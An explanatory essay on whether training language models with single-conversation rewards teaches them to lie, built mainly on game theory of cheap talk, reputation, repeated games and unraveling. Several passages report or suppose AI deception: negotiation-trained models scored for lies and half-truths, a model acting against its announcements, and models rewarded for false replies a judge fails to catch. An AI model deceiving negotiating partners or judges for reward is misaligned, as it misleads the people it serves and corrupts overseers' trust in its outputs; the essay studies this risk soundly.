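# Reputation, repeated dealings and single-conversation rewards: does scoring each conversation alone teach language models to lie?

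## Why might scoring one conversation at a time encourage lying?

One standard economic explanation for honesty between people with conflicting interests is that they expect to deal with each other again. A seller who lies today may lose the buyer's trust and future business. In part of the training for large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, developers score a model's reply, adjust the model to make high-scoring replies more likely, and move on to an unrelated prompt. The score usually covers only one reply or conversation, so a lie that earns a high score brings no later penalty.

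The argument that scoring each conversation alone teaches models to lie depends on a theory of why people tell the truth, a description of how developers train models, and an inference connecting the two. Most of the argument's vocabulary comes from the theory.

### Cheap talk

The simplest economic model of communication, set out in Sobel's *Cheap Talk* (2007), has a sender and a receiver. Chance fixes some fact, the sender learns it and sends a message, and the receiver, who has only the message to go on, takes an action. Both then get payoffs that depend on the fact and the action but not on the message. That last condition makes the talk "cheap", meaning that messages are free to send and bind nobody, so they matter only through their effect on the receiver.

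Cheap talk can still be informative. Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, imagine a firm, Rayco, that must give a new employee, Sally, either a demanding job or an undemanding one. Sally knows whether her ability is high or low, but Rayco thinks the two equally likely. If a low-ability Sally would be miserable in the demanding job, she has no reason to claim high ability, because Rayco would then give her that job. She therefore tells the truth, and Rayco believes her.

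Now suppose that the demanding job pays better and that Rayco can't easily monitor performance in it. Sally gets 2 from that job whatever her ability, and at most 1 from the other. She will say "high" whether or not it is true, so Rayco learns nothing from her answer and relies on what it believed before she spoke, which favors the undemanding job. Sally does worst if her ability is high, because she then gets 0 even though her claim is true.

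Economists call a set of strategies an equilibrium when no party gains by changing its own strategy alone. Every game of cheap talk has a "babbling" equilibrium, in which the sender's messages carry no information and the receiver ignores them. If Rayco ignores Sally, she gains nothing by changing what she says, and if what she says has nothing to do with her ability, Rayco loses nothing by ignoring it. Farrell and Rabin think babbling is an absurd prediction when Sally has no motive to lie, because people who share a language start from the usual meaning of a message and then ask why the speaker would want them to believe it.

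When a sender wants the receiver to take the same action whatever the facts, there may be no better outcome than babbling, where messages carry no information. Wolitzky (2024), in *Lecture 4* of a course at MIT, gives this as a case in which every equilibrium is uninformative. Sobel concludes that cheap talk about product quality does not work, because the owner of a bad product wants the sale just as much as the owner of a good one.

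### One seller, one buyer, one meeting

In a simple example, a seller has an item that is equally likely to be good or bad, and only he knows which. Any sale earns him 4. The buyer gains 4 from a good item and loses 6 on a bad one. If she doesn't buy, both get 0.

A buyer who knows nothing about an item's quality would gain 4 half the time and lose 6 half the time, an average of −1, so she doesn't buy. If she gets honest advice and believes it, she buys only the good items, and she and the seller each earn 2 on average.

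| What happens | Seller's average | Buyer's average |
|---|---|---|
| The buyer ignores the seller and stays away | 0 | 0 |
| The seller is honest and the buyer believes him | 2 | 2 |
| The seller always says "good" and the buyer believes him | 4 | −1 |

Both parties prefer honest trade to no trade, but in a single meeting honest trade is not an equilibrium. If the buyer believes whatever she hears, a seller with a bad item gets 0 for admitting it is bad and 4 for calling it good, so he lies.

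The buyer can follow this reasoning as well as the seller can. If *p* is her estimate, after hearing him, of the chance that the item is good, then buying is worth 4*p* − 6(1 − *p*), or 10*p* − 6, so she needs *p* to be at least 0.6. Whether his item is good or bad, the seller picks the message most likely to bring a sale, so all the messages he uses must be equally likely to bring one. But her estimates have to average 0.5, the true share of good items, so at least one of those messages leaves her at 0.5 or below, and she refuses. Since the messages all sell equally often, none of them sells. A rational buyer therefore ignores the talk and keeps her money, and a seller with a good item can't change that by talking.

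Farrell and Rabin remark in a footnote that people seem to lie less, and to question each other less, than game theory predicts. One possible explanation is that sellers in real markets seldom deal with a buyer only once.

Economists call a single encounter the stage game. When the same two people play it repeatedly, a lie about a bad item still brings the seller 4 today. But if the buyer finds out and stops listening, the seller loses honest trade worth 2 on average at every later meeting. The discount factor, δ, is a number between 0 and 1 that gives the weight of the next encounter relative to this one. With δ at 0.9, the 2 that the seller expects next time counts as 1.8 now. δ can also represent the chance that there is a next meeting. At δ = 0, the seller's choice is the same as in a single encounter, but above some threshold of δ, honesty becomes the better policy.

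### How developers score a language model

Reinforcement learning is the trial-and-error method behind the scoring. It adjusts the learner's rule for choosing what to say or do, called the policy, to increase a number called the reward. The algorithm adds up rewards over a stretch of interaction called an episode and doesn't count anything that happens after the episode ends.

The classic way to train chatbots is reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare replies, a second model learns to predict which replies people prefer, and its predictions serve as the reward. Each episode usually consists of one prompt and one reply. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), which describes ChatGPT's forerunner InstructGPT, uses an environment that presents a customer's prompt, takes a reply, produces a reward and ends the episode. Lambert's textbook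 *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes this structure as standard and adds that the reply has no influence on which prompt comes next. A 2026 statistical treatment with the same main title also describes many of the methods as treating prompts as independent of one another.

Lambert writes that implementations usually set the discount factor to 1. This factor applies to the pieces of text within one reply, so rewards later in the reply count in full, but nothing after the reply counts. It is a different quantity from δ, which applies between meetings.

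Developers can also score a whole conversation as one unit. In *GameTalk*, Conchello Vendrell, Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar (2026) trained models to use conversation in games such as rock-paper-scissors and a bargaining problem. They used a single reward, computed from the outcome at the end of the episode, to train the models' private reasoning, dialogue and moves. The opponent was another language model, which they kept fixed.

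The study closest to the case of the seller and buyer is *Used Car Salesbots?* (Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen, 2026), which had language models haggle over groceries. In its illustration, a seller can get $1.00 for a bag of rice on the open market and a buyer can get one there for $2.00, so any price in between suits both. When a model was trained to bargain, its reward was the share of that gap it captured, or zero if there was no deal. For the rice seller, a price of $1.50 would score 0.5 and a price of $1.80 would score 0.8. The score does not depend on whether the seller told the truth about its costs or on what the buyer thinks of the deal afterward. Each negotiation ran over several rounds, but the models kept no memory from one negotiation to the next.

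### What counts as a lie

Researchers measure dishonesty in different ways, so some of their results look contradictory until one knows which measure each team used. Rogers, Zeckhauser and colleagues (2017), in *Artful Paltering*, separate three things that the owner of a car with a faulty transmission might do: say that the transmission works great, which is a false statement; keep quiet about it, which is withholding; or palter, which means using true statements to create a false impression, perhaps by mentioning that a mechanic serviced the car last month. Strictly, only the false statement is a lie, and deception is the broader term. Miceli-Barone and colleagues put all three on one honesty scale from 0 to 4, with a language model as judge. Outright lies score 0, misleading but technically true claims 1, withholding 2, and openness 3 or 4. An average of 1 could therefore come from steady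 half-truths or from an even mix of lies and withholding. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Lie*, instead look for mismatches between what a model privately plans, what it publicly announces and what it then does. In their game about splitting a restaurant bill, the model Llama-4-Maverick acted contrary to its announcement in 98.4% of cases, but it did so by announcing the expensive dish and ordering the cheap one, which left the whole table better off. None of these measures requires that a model intend to deceive, and Miceli-Barone and colleagues say explicitly that they use words like "lying" as metaphors.

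### The argument

The worry about single-conversation rewards can now take the form of three premises.

1. People negotiate mostly truthfully because they expect future dealings.
2. Training on single-conversation rewards contains no future dealings.
3. Such training therefore selects lies wherever lies pay.

*Truthful AI* (2021) raises a version of this worry, comparing reinforcement learning from human interaction to the way writers learn which headlines get more clicks. It forecasts that on certain tasks the method will not produce truthful systems by default. The three premises add a reason, which is that the training leaves out the repeated dealings and concern for reputation that keep people honest.

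Each premise needs its own test. If any premise fails, the argument fails too, though models might still learn to lie for some other reason.

The premise about people makes one claim about how often negotiators tell the truth and another, harder to establish, about why. Rogers and colleagues name two consequences that could deter someone from deceiving. Deception that is discovered damages reputations and long-term relationships, and even undiscovered deception makes it harder for deceivers to think of themselves as moral people. A traveler selling something to a stranger in a town he will never visit again has little reason to fear the first consequence, but he still faces the second. The argument requires fear of losing future dealings to be the main reason negotiators tell the truth, so the evidence that matters most is how people behave when they know they won't deal with each other again.

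Whether scoring one conversation at a time encourages lying depends partly on what the score includes. If the episode ends with the conversation, the score leaves out later meetings, but the reward designer can still penalize a false statement within the conversation, where a judge with access to the facts might catch it. Lambert also notes that developers can model an exchange of many turns as one longer episode. In principle, an episode could be long enough to include several meetings with the same partner.

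The final premise applies only "wherever lies pay", which means that a lie must change what the receiver does and the change must raise the score. No lie raises the seller's profit against the fully rational buyer in the example, so training him on profit would not favor lying over any other noise. If the buyer takes him at his word, he can gain 4 by lying about each bad item. If the trainers hold the buyer fixed, as Conchello Vendrell and colleagues did with their opponent, she does not become warier from one training round to the next, however often the seller fools her. In ordinary training from human feedback, the person comparing two replies may be both receiver and judge, and a false reply is rewarded if that person prefers it without noticing that it is false. The number of rewarded lies a model comes across in training therefore depends on who receives its messages and what they can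 check.

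## When does an open-ended future keep a speaker honest?

Suppose the seller and buyer from the example meet repeatedly, and neither knows of a last meeting. A known last meeting changes the answer, as the next section explains. Each time, the seller offers a new item that has a 50% chance of being good. The buyer believes him until she discovers a lie, and after that she ignores what he says and buys nothing from him.

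### What a lie costs the seller

The seller is tempted to lie only when his item is bad. Calling it good then earns him 4, but with probability *q*, the detection probability, she finds out before they next meet. Her trust is worth 2 per meeting to him on average, so losing it costs him 2δ at the next meeting, 2δ² at the one after, and so on, which adds up to 2δ/(1 − δ). He bears this loss only if she finds out, so he does at least as well by being honest when

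4 ≤ *q* × 2δ/(1 − δ), which rearranges to δ ≥ 2/(2 + *q*).

This compares a single lie with none, but the same threshold applies to repeated lying. A seller who calls every bad item good until the buyer catches him earns more than an honest one only if δ is below that threshold.

If δ is the chance of another meeting, the pair can expect 1/(1 − δ) meetings, including the present one. At the threshold, that number is 1 + 2/*q*.

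| Chance that she discovers a lie (*q*) | Lowest δ that supports honesty | Expected meetings |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2/3 | 3 |
| 1/2 | 4/5 | 5 |
| 1/4 | 8/9 | 9 |
| 1/10 | 20/21 | 21 |
| 0 | none | no number is enough |

If every lie is discovered, a fairly short relationship is enough to keep the seller honest. If one lie in four is discovered, he must expect about nine meetings. If no lies are discovered, even an endless relationship gives him no reason to tell the truth.

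The kind of deception matters too. If a seller says that a transmission works well, the buyer can hold it against him when the transmission fails. If he mentions only that it was serviced last month, she may never decide whether he misled her. That lowers *q*, so a future long enough to deter the false statement may not deter the half-truth.

The size of the temptation also matters. With δ at 0.9, the seller's future with this buyer is worth 18 to him, so he will lie for any single sale that brings more than that, even if she is certain to find out. The same relationship may therefore keep him honest when he sells her groceries but not when he sells her a house.

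The future also has to be profitable. Rasmusen's textbook chapter *Reputation and Repeated Games with Symmetric Information* (2005) illustrates this with a model from Klein and Leffler. A firm can make a good product at cost *c* or a worthless one for nothing, and customers who get a worthless one never come back. If the interest rate per period is *r*, the firm stays honest only at a price of at least (1 + *r*)*c*. At a price equal to *c*, it would have no future profit to lose by cheating, so customers have to pay a premium to keep it honest.

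So far the buyer has never blamed an honest seller. Suppose that a good item fails through bad luck with probability *f*, and that she can't tell such a failure from a lie. The threshold becomes δ ≥ 2/(2 + *q* − *f*). With *q* at 1/4 and *f* at 1/20, the seller must expect eleven meetings instead of nine. If good items fail as often as the buyer detects bad ones, no amount of patience is enough. Even if the seller is always honest, and every failure is therefore an accident, the buyer has to punish him for failures, because a seller who knew that she excused them could lie freely. If her distrust is permanent, an accident will eventually end even an honest relationship.

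### What the folk theorem promises

Her distrust need not be permanent. The general result behind the seller's calculation is the folk theorem, so named, according to Rasmusen, because its origins are hazy. Fudenberg and Maskin (1986), in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*, proved a version for players who discount the future. The version for two players assumes that the game has no end and that each player sees what the other has done. Any pair of average payoffs they could reach in the stage game can then arise in some equilibrium of the repeated game if δ is close enough to 1, provided that each player gets more than the level to which the other could hold him by trying to hurt him. The threats in this equilibrium are credible, because at every point each player does best by carrying out whatever punishment is due. With three or more players,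 it must also be possible to change one player's payoff without moving everyone else's in step, so that the group can reward those who do the punishing.

In the two-player proof, the players punish a deviation by holding down each other's payoffs for a set number of rounds, then return to cooperating. With δ at 0.9, three meetings without trust are enough to deter the seller from lying if every lie is discovered. If only one in four lies is discovered, it takes 21 such meetings.

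Fudenberg and Maskin assume that neither player has private information about the payoffs, whereas the seller knows the quality of his item and the buyer doesn't. Kivinen and Kuzmics (2026) explain in *Renegotiation-Proof Cheap Talk* that the same conclusion still holds for repeated cheap talk, as long as the truth comes out after each round.

The theorem covers far more than honest trade. In the example, each party can hold the other's payoff to 0, the buyer by never buying and the seller by talking nonsense. If both are patient enough, they can therefore sustain honest trade, which is worth 2 to each. They can also sustain an arrangement in which the seller is honest only at every other meeting, or one in which the buyer knowingly takes so many bad items that she gains almost nothing.

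Babbling is also an equilibrium at every value of δ. If the buyer will ignore the seller at all future meetings regardless of what the seller does today, the seller gains no trust by being honest today. Rasmusen concludes that pointing out that some behavior can arise in equilibrium in an infinitely repeated game is meaningless, because practically any behavior can.

That weakens the premise that expected future dealings keep negotiators truthful. An open-ended future makes honesty possible between people with conflicting interests, but the theory doesn't predict it. Something else, perhaps custom or the habit of taking words at their usual meaning, has to explain why a pair settles on honest trade when they could also have settled on babbling. A later section covers the laboratory evidence on whether people do settle on honest trade.

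### One seller and a stream of buyers

Many sellers seldom see the same customer twice. Fudenberg, Kreps and Maskin (1990), in *Repeated Games with Long-run and Short-run Players*, study a player who stays in the game forever and faces opponents who each play once but know everything that happened before they arrived. A one-time buyer will never sacrifice anything to punish the seller for later buyers' benefit. But refusing to buy from a known liar is no sacrifice, so the seller's threshold stays the same, except that *q* is now the chance that a lie enters the record that future buyers see.

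In *Persuasion for the Long-Run*, Best and Quigley (2016) analyze a similar example. A construction firm proposes one project to each of a series of mayors. One project in three is good for the city, and only the firm knows which. The firm earns 1 from every approval, while a mayor gains 1 from approving a good project and loses 1 from approving a bad one. An honest firm averages 1/3 per term and can gain 1 by lying about a bad project, so honesty requires the value of its future honest earnings, δ/(3(1 − δ)), to exceed 1, which means δ must be above 3/4. Each mayor must also be able to see all the firm's earlier reports and how the projects turned out.

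A seller with a public record might hope to earn more by lying sometimes than by always being honest. Suppose he calls every good item and two-thirds of the bad ones "good". He is right 60 percent of the time when he says "good", which is just enough for a rational buyer to buy. He sells at five meetings out of six and averages about 3.33 per meeting, compared with 2 if he were honest, while the buyers' average gain falls to 0.

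But buyers can't see his policy, only single statements and single items, so nothing holds him to two-thirds. He will lie about some bad items and admit to others only if both choices are worth the same to him, so each lie must lose him enough trust to cancel the 4 it brings. He then does no better than if he had admitted to every bad item, and his average can't exceed 2. Fudenberg and colleagues prove a general version of this limit. In one of their examples, the long-run player's best payoff drops from 3 to 2 when opponents see only what she did and not how she randomized. In the firm's case, Best and Quigley find equilibria with lying. These run in cycles in which mayors ignore the firm for a while after each lie they detect, and both sides are worse off as a result.

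The ceiling depends on buyers knowing what the seller wants. Pei (2020) shows in *Repeated Communication with Private Lying Cost* that when buyers don't know how much the seller dislikes lying, a patient seller can in some cases earn close to what he would by committing himself in advance. A separate section covers credibility under that kind of uncertainty.

Better records can also raise the most a seller can earn, because they can make him believable even if he sometimes lies. Best and Quigley describe a device called a "Coin and Cup", which gives the seller a private random draw before he speaks and makes the draw public after the buyer has acted. The seller could then lie only when the draw allowed it, and later buyers could check that he had followed this rule. If the quality of each item also becomes public afterward, a sufficiently patient seller earns the full 3.33 and his buyers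 gain nothing. Best and Quigley suggest that rating platforms could play a similar role. A site that grades sellers in broad bands, over long periods of sales, can leave room for a small share of lies.

A seller with a bad rating can usually leave a platform and rejoin under another name, as Wolitzky (2022) points out in *Cooperation in Large Societies*, a survey of the theory. He then loses only the difference between an established seller's prospects and a newcomer's. One remedy is to make newcomers trade on poor terms for a time, so that starting again is expensive. Buyers may also hesitate to report a cheat who can rate them in return, which lowers *q*. On eBay in 2006 and 2007, sellers tended to leave their ratings shortly after buyers did, especially when both ratings were negative. In 2008 the company stopped letting sellers give buyers negative ratings.

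### Strangers without a record

Without the record, people who are paired at random from a large group and can't recognize one another know only what happened in their own encounters, so a cheat's next partner will have heard nothing about him.

Cooperation can survive even so, as Kandori (1992) showed in *Social Norms and Community Enforcement*. The paper uses the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by cheating, whatever the other does, but both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual cheating. Each player cooperates until a partner cheats them, then cheats everyone they meet. Those partners do the same, so one act of cheating spreads through the group until it comes back to the person who started it.

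Pei's *Lecture 16* (2023) sets out the weak points of Kandori's result. Someone whom a stranger has just cheated may prefer to go on cooperating, because that slows the spread of cheating. The result therefore requires that cooperating with a cheat bring a large loss, and the required loss becomes implausibly large as the group grows. A single mistake is also enough to destroy cooperation everywhere. Ellison (1994), in *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Anonymous Random Matching*, fixed much of this. In the simplest version, a public random signal occasionally triggers an amnesty, after which everyone goes back to cooperating. This milder punishment works for any size of loss if players are patient enough, and it tolerates a little noise. Ellison then showed that cooperation doesn't need the public signal.

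Buying and selling is harder to police this way. In the prisoner's dilemma, a victim who starts cheating others profits at once. A buyer who has just met a dishonest seller gains nothing by refusing the next one, who is probably honest, so she keeps buying and word of the cheating spreads no further. Pei describes a solution by Deb and González-Díaz that works in large communities of very patient people, though it is hard to imagine a market working like this. Sellers behave well for a long first stretch, during which cheated buyers do nothing. In a second stretch, all sellers deliver poor quality and buyers are supposed to put up with it. After that, sellers return to good behavior permanently. Buyers who were cheated earlier begin refusing during the bad stretch, when they lose nothing by refusing.

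*The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Anonymous Random Matching* (Deb, Sugaya and Wolitzky, 2019) gives the most general result of this kind. It applies to nearly any two-player game within a single population, and Deb and colleagues say the approach extends to separate communities. Players see only their current partner's action and have no names, records or conversation. They rely on their own memories and a count of the rounds, and they pass news of cheating by playing coded sequences of moves. Larger groups need more patient players. Deb and colleagues call the theorem a benchmark and say the construction is much too complicated to describe real behavior.

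All these results assume that a victim sees at once what the partner did. For a lie, this means that *q* is 1, but a buyer who never learns that a seller lied to her cannot tell others about it.

They also assume that everyone responds to incentives. In *Do a Few Bad Apples Spoil the Barrel?*, Sugaya and Wolitzky (2020) let some members of the group be "bad types" who never cooperate. They prove that, under a fairly mild assumption about how many bad types there are, cooperation among anonymous players becomes impossible in large groups. Letting players recognize one another helps little if the square root of the group's size is large compared with 1/(1 − δ), the expected number of meetings. For people who expect about 100 meetings, this suggests groups well beyond 10,000.

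Wolitzky's survey concludes that communities need sanctions aimed at particular people and a good deal of information about who did what. Kandori had already shown that if everyone carries a label reflecting past conduct, a folk theorem holds even among people who keep changing partners. The traveler who sells something in a town he will never visit again has no such label, and theories of infection give little reason to expect that fear of the townspeople will keep him honest.

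### The temptation to forgive

The buyer's threat to stop listening has another weakness, even when the same two people meet forever and every lie is discovered. Carrying it out lowers both their payoffs from 2 per meeting to 0, so after a lie the seller can truthfully say that they would both be better off starting afresh. If he can count on her agreeing, the threat no longer deters him. Shortening the punishment to three meetings doesn't solve the problem, since both would still gain by skipping it.

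Kivinen and Kuzmics compare the buyer's rule to the proverb that begins "Fool me once, shame on you", and remark that no parent of an occasionally untruthful child wants to follow it. They ask what remains possible if the parties never carry out a punishment when both would rather switch to another part of the same agreement. Equilibria that meet this condition are called renegotiation-proof.

Their main theorem has two conditions. The receiver must have a single best action in each possible state, different for each state, and the sender must sometimes prefer another action. Both conditions hold when a buyer wants to buy good items and refuse bad ones, while the seller wants to sell either. Under these conditions, any renegotiation-proof equilibrium leaves the receiver at least a fixed amount worse off than if the sender were completely honest and the receiver made full use of the information,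 and more patience doesn't close this gap.

The receiver's threat to punish the speaker is credible only if she does at least as well while punishing as she did before. If she was already getting the best payoff the game allows, she can match it only by continuing to hear the truth and act on it, which doesn't punish the speaker.

She therefore has to leave some of the gains to the sender in normal times. In the seller and buyer example, Kivinen and Kuzmics's conditions imply that she must knowingly buy at least a quarter of the items he admits are bad. If she buys exactly a quarter, he averages 2.5 per meeting and she averages 1.25. If he lies, she stops buying the items he admits are bad and also turns down three in eight of the items he calls good. His average then drops to 1.25. Hers stays at 1.25, because avoiding all the bad items makes up for the good ones she misses, so she has no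 reason to end the punishment.

Kivinen and Kuzmics give the example of a politician who can't dismiss a well-informed official and so must sometimes do what the official prefers. They suggest that a customer may likewise have to pay a trusted seller a premium or occasionally accept something that doesn't quite suit. In their yes-or-no example, where interests conflict two-thirds of the time, the receiver can get at most 5/6 of the full-honesty payoff, compared with 2/3 from ignoring the sender. The sender can be perfectly truthful in these arrangements, but the same outcomes can arise when the sender shades the truth and the receiver pretends to believe it, so a lasting compromise doesn't guarantee honest speech.

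The result applies to a receiver who has nowhere else to go for information. Kivinen and Kuzmics also give an example in which the receiver has an alternative action that is just as good for her and much worse for the sender. She can then punish the sender without making herself worse off, and full honesty becomes possible again. By the same reasoning, a buyer with an equally good shop next door has less reason to forgive a lying seller than a buyer who depends on a single shop.

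## Why does honesty unravel when the last meeting is known?

Suppose the seller and buyer know from the start that they will meet exactly ten times. The buyer discovers every lie before the next meeting, and the seller values later sales as much as today's. Honest trade at all ten meetings would earn each of them 20 on average.

At the tenth meeting the seller has no later trade to lose. If the buyer believed him, he would call a bad item good, so she ignores him and buys nothing, whatever he did at the first nine meetings. A lie at the ninth meeting therefore can't lose him a sale at the tenth, because she won't buy then anyway. He would lie at the ninth too, and she knows it, so she buys nothing. The same reasoning applies to the eighth meeting, the seventh, and so on back to the first, so they never trade and both end up with 0.

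Economists call this way of reasoning backward induction, and the collapse it produces unraveling. A thousand meetings would unravel just as ten do.

If the pair instead always had a 90 percent chance of meeting again, they would also expect ten meetings, but honest trade would be possible, since 0.9 is above the threshold of 2/3. This works because the chance of continuing stays constant. Rasmusen points out that an uncertain end doesn't help if it must come before some known date, because the time remaining still shrinks to zero.

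Cooperation can unravel even without a last meeting. Benoît and Krishna (1998), in *The Folk Theorems for Repeated Games*, describe a prisoner's dilemma in which players who both cooperate get 2 each, and a player who cheats a cooperator gets 5. The chance of another round keeps falling toward one half but never reaches it. Eventually, future cooperation is worth only about 2, less than the 3 gained by cheating, so cooperation unravels backward from there. If cheating pays 4 instead of 5, players who are patient enough can sustain cooperation.

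The argument about the ten meetings depends on three assumptions. The number of meetings must be common knowledge, which means that both parties know it, both know that the other knows it, and so on without end. The seller's motives must also be common knowledge. A single meeting must have only one equilibrium outcome, here no trade, so that nothing at the tenth meeting can depend on what happened at the ninth. Relaxing any one of these assumptions can restore cooperation. *Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma When the Number of Stages Is Not Commonly Known* proves that a very small departure from common knowledge of the number of meetings is enough.

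### The chain-store paradox

The best-known case of unraveling concerns threats. A chain store has branches in 20 towns, and in one town after another, a local rival decides whether to open a competing shop. Kreps and Wilson (1982) analyze a game of this kind in *Reputation and Imperfect Information*. With one choice of payoffs, if the rival stays out, she gets 0 and the store gets 2. If she enters and the store accommodates her, she gets 1/2 and the store gets 0. If she enters and the store starts a price war, she loses 1/2 and the store loses 1.

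Reinhard Selten showed in 1978 that backward induction leads the store to accommodate every rival, although common sense suggests fighting the first few to frighten off the rest. In the last town the store has nobody left to frighten, so it accommodates the rival. A fight in the town before can't change that, so the store accommodates there too. The same reasoning applies to each earlier town, so every rival enters. The game has another equilibrium, in which the store would fight any rival and none enters, but it depends on a threat that the store would not carry out if a rival entered.

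Kreps and Wilson resolved the paradox by assuming the rivals are slightly unsure of the store's motives. The rivals think there is a small chance, λ, that the store is "tough", meaning that it enjoys price wars and always fights. This chance is the store's reputation for toughness. We can see its effect by working backward from the last meeting again.

In the last town an ordinary store accommodates and a tough one fights, so the rival stays out only if λ is above 1/2.

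With two towns left, an ordinary store that accommodates reveals that it is ordinary, and the last rival then enters. Fighting costs the store 1 but might keep her out, which is worth 2. If λ is below 1/2, an ordinary store fights only some of the time in equilibrium. If it always fought, the last rival would learn nothing from a fight and would enter anyway. If it never fought, a single fight would convince her that the store was tough, so fighting would be well worth its cost. The store therefore fights just often enough that a fight raises λ to exactly 1/2. The last rival is then indifferent and stays out half the time, so fighting gains the store 1 on average, which equals its cost. This requires the overall chance of a fight, counting both types of store, to be 2λ, where λ is the value before the fight. A rival deciding with two towns left stays out if that chance is above 1/2, which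 means λ is above 1/4.

With three towns left, a fight has to raise λ to 1/4, and by the same calculation the rival stays out if λ is above 1/8. Each additional town halves the reputation the store needs to keep a rival out.

If λ is 1/10, the first 17 of the 20 rivals stay out, and the first 11 still do if λ is only 1/1,000. An ordinary store never has to fight these early rivals, because they expect it to fight to protect its reputation while that reputation is still valuable.

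Milgrom and Roberts (1982), in *Predation, Reputation, and Entry Deterrence*, reached a similar conclusion in more detailed models of an industry. They also showed that reputation can still deter rivals who all know that the store is ordinary, as long as each is unsure whether the others know it.

### A partner who might be committed

The same idea can sustain cooperation. In *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma*, Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues (1982) consider two players, here called Ann and Ben, who know how many rounds they will play. Ann thinks there is a small chance that Ben can only play tit-for-tat, cooperating in the first round and then copying her previous move. Suppose this chance is 1/10. Suppose also that each player gets 1 if both cooperate and 0 if both cheat, and that if only one cheats, the cheat gets 1.5 and the other loses 1.

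If an ordinary Ben cheats Ann after she has cooperated, he reveals that he is not committed to tit-for-tat. By backward induction, both then cheat for the rest of the game, so cheating earns him at most 1.5 in total.

Ann can always cooperate until Ben cheats her and then cheat for good. With *n* rounds left, this strategy is worth at least *n*/10 − 1 to her, because there is a 1/10 chance that they cooperate in every round and she can lose 1 only once. If Ben plays tit-for-tat, his total stays within 2.5 of hers. He can therefore expect more from keeping up the pretense when more rounds are left, while his gain from cheating does not grow.

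With these payoffs, the proof implies that Ben is certain to play tit-for-tat while more than 72 rounds remain. If the players also avoid any equilibrium when another would be better for both of them, all cheating happens in the last 73 rounds, whether the game lasts 100 rounds or 10,000. These are upper limits, and Kreps and colleagues note that the true numbers can be far lower.

Whether doubt about the other player sustains cooperation depends on the kind of doubt. If Ann suspects only that Ben enjoys mutual cooperation, and both know that she would rather cheat, they both cheat in every round.

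The buyer is in a better position than Ann because she cannot exploit an honest seller. Let λ now be her estimate of the chance that the seller always tells the truth. Suppose every other seller would lie at the tenth meeting. If she acts on the word "good", she gains 4 on the half of items that are good, and on the bad half she loses 6 whenever the seller is an opportunist. Her average is 2 − 3(1 − λ), so she buys if λ is at least 1/3, in which case the first step of the backward induction fails. At earlier meetings a smaller λ can be enough, because an opportunist who could still lose later sales has some reason to tell the truth. The next section extends this with Sobel's model of credibility.

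Kreps and Wilson themselves suspected that an analyst could obtain almost any outcome by choosing the right small doubt, and that game theory gives no way to choose it. Fudenberg and Maskin later proved a result of this sort, in which different outcomes could require different kinds of irrational player. Benoît and Krishna showed in 1998 that a single kind can support them all. A buyer's suspicion that the seller is incurably honest can therefore explain honest trade in a finite relationship, but only if buyers actually hold it.

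### Something to lose at the last meeting

Cooperation can also survive a known end when everyone's motives are certain, provided that the last meeting has both a good equilibrium and a bad one. Suppose the seller and buyer share a van home after each meeting. She drives, and he knows which of two roads is clear. Each of them gains 10 if she picks the right one. He has no reason to mislead her, so it is an equilibrium for him to tell the truth and for her to believe him. There is also a "babbling" equilibrium, in which what he says is unrelated to which road is clear and she ignores it. She then has to guess, and each of them gets 5 on average.

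They can now agree that she will believe him about the roads as long as he has never lied to her about an item. She still buys nothing at the tenth meeting. But a lie at the ninth would gain him 4 and lose him 5 on the last drive home, so he tells the truth at the ninth meeting and all the earlier ones, and honest trade lasts for nine of the ten meetings.

Benoit and Krishna (1985), in *Finitely Repeated Games*, proved that under weak conditions the folk theorem holds approximately even for games with a known end, as long as they have enough rounds. The main condition is that every player does better in some equilibrium of the stage game than in another. In the last rounds, the players rotate through each one's favorite equilibrium, but if someone has cheated, they play his least favorite instead. This threat only has to deter cheating near the end, since earlier rounds leave time for ordinary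 punishments. Smith (1995), in *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for the Perfect Finite Horizon Folk Theorem*, showed that it is enough for one player to have two different equilibrium payoffs, if the players can then use that difference to discipline the others one at a time.

In the van example, the threat works only if the buyer would ignore what the man says about the road, even though he has no motive to lie about it and guessing hurts her as much as him. Farrell and Rabin called babbling absurd in just this situation. If she would believe him about the road regardless, honest trade unravels again.

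### How people play when they know the end

Backward induction predicts that people in a repeated prisoner's dilemma with a known end will cheat from the first round. Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel tested this with students at New York University in *Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner’s Dilemma* (2017). Each student played 20 or 30 of these games for money, each with a new randomly chosen partner. A game lasted four or eight rounds, and the students knew which.

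When both players cooperated, each earned 51 points per round, and when both cheated, each earned 39. If only one cheated, the cheat got 63 and the cooperator 22 in the "easy" version, and 87 and 5 in the "difficult" version.

Embrey and colleagues also calculated how likely a partner must be to cooperate before it makes sense to begin by cooperating. They considered only two strategies, cheating throughout and cooperating until the other player cheats. The table gives this probability and the share of players who cooperated in the first and last rounds, comparing each student's games 1–15 with games 16–30.

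| Version | Chance of a cooperative partner needed | First round, early → late games | Last round, early → late games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy, 8 rounds | 19% | 79.7% → 88.2% | 9.0% → 3.0% |
| Easy, 4 rounds | 41% | 49.0% → 45.2% | 10.4% → 3.8% |
| Difficult, 8 rounds | 41% | 49.3% → 57.1% | 7.9% → 4.0% |
| Difficult, 4 rounds | 100% | 29.1% → 19.5% | 4.1% → 3.2% |

Many students began by cooperating, and almost all of them cheated in the last round. Cooperating is equally risky in the games in the two middle rows, although one game is twice as long as the other. First-round cooperation did not differ significantly between them, which is evidence against the common explanation that people cooperate in longer games because they can't reason back through so many rounds.

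As the students gained experience, they more often cooperated up to some round and cheated from then on. The best reply to a partner who will start cheating in round six is to start in round five, so cooperation tends to break down earlier as more students play this way. In the easy eight-round game, cooperation lasted about six rounds in early games and four or five in later ones. Among pairs who got past the first round, the round in which cheating most commonly began moved one round earlier for every ten games played.

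Earlier experiments gave seemingly conflicting results on whether experience makes cooperation break down sooner. Embrey and colleagues reanalyzed five of them, with 340 subjects, and found two kinds of learning with opposite effects. Beginners often cheat early and then try to cooperate again. As they stop doing this, cooperation rises in the opening rounds, even while it is already unraveling from the end.

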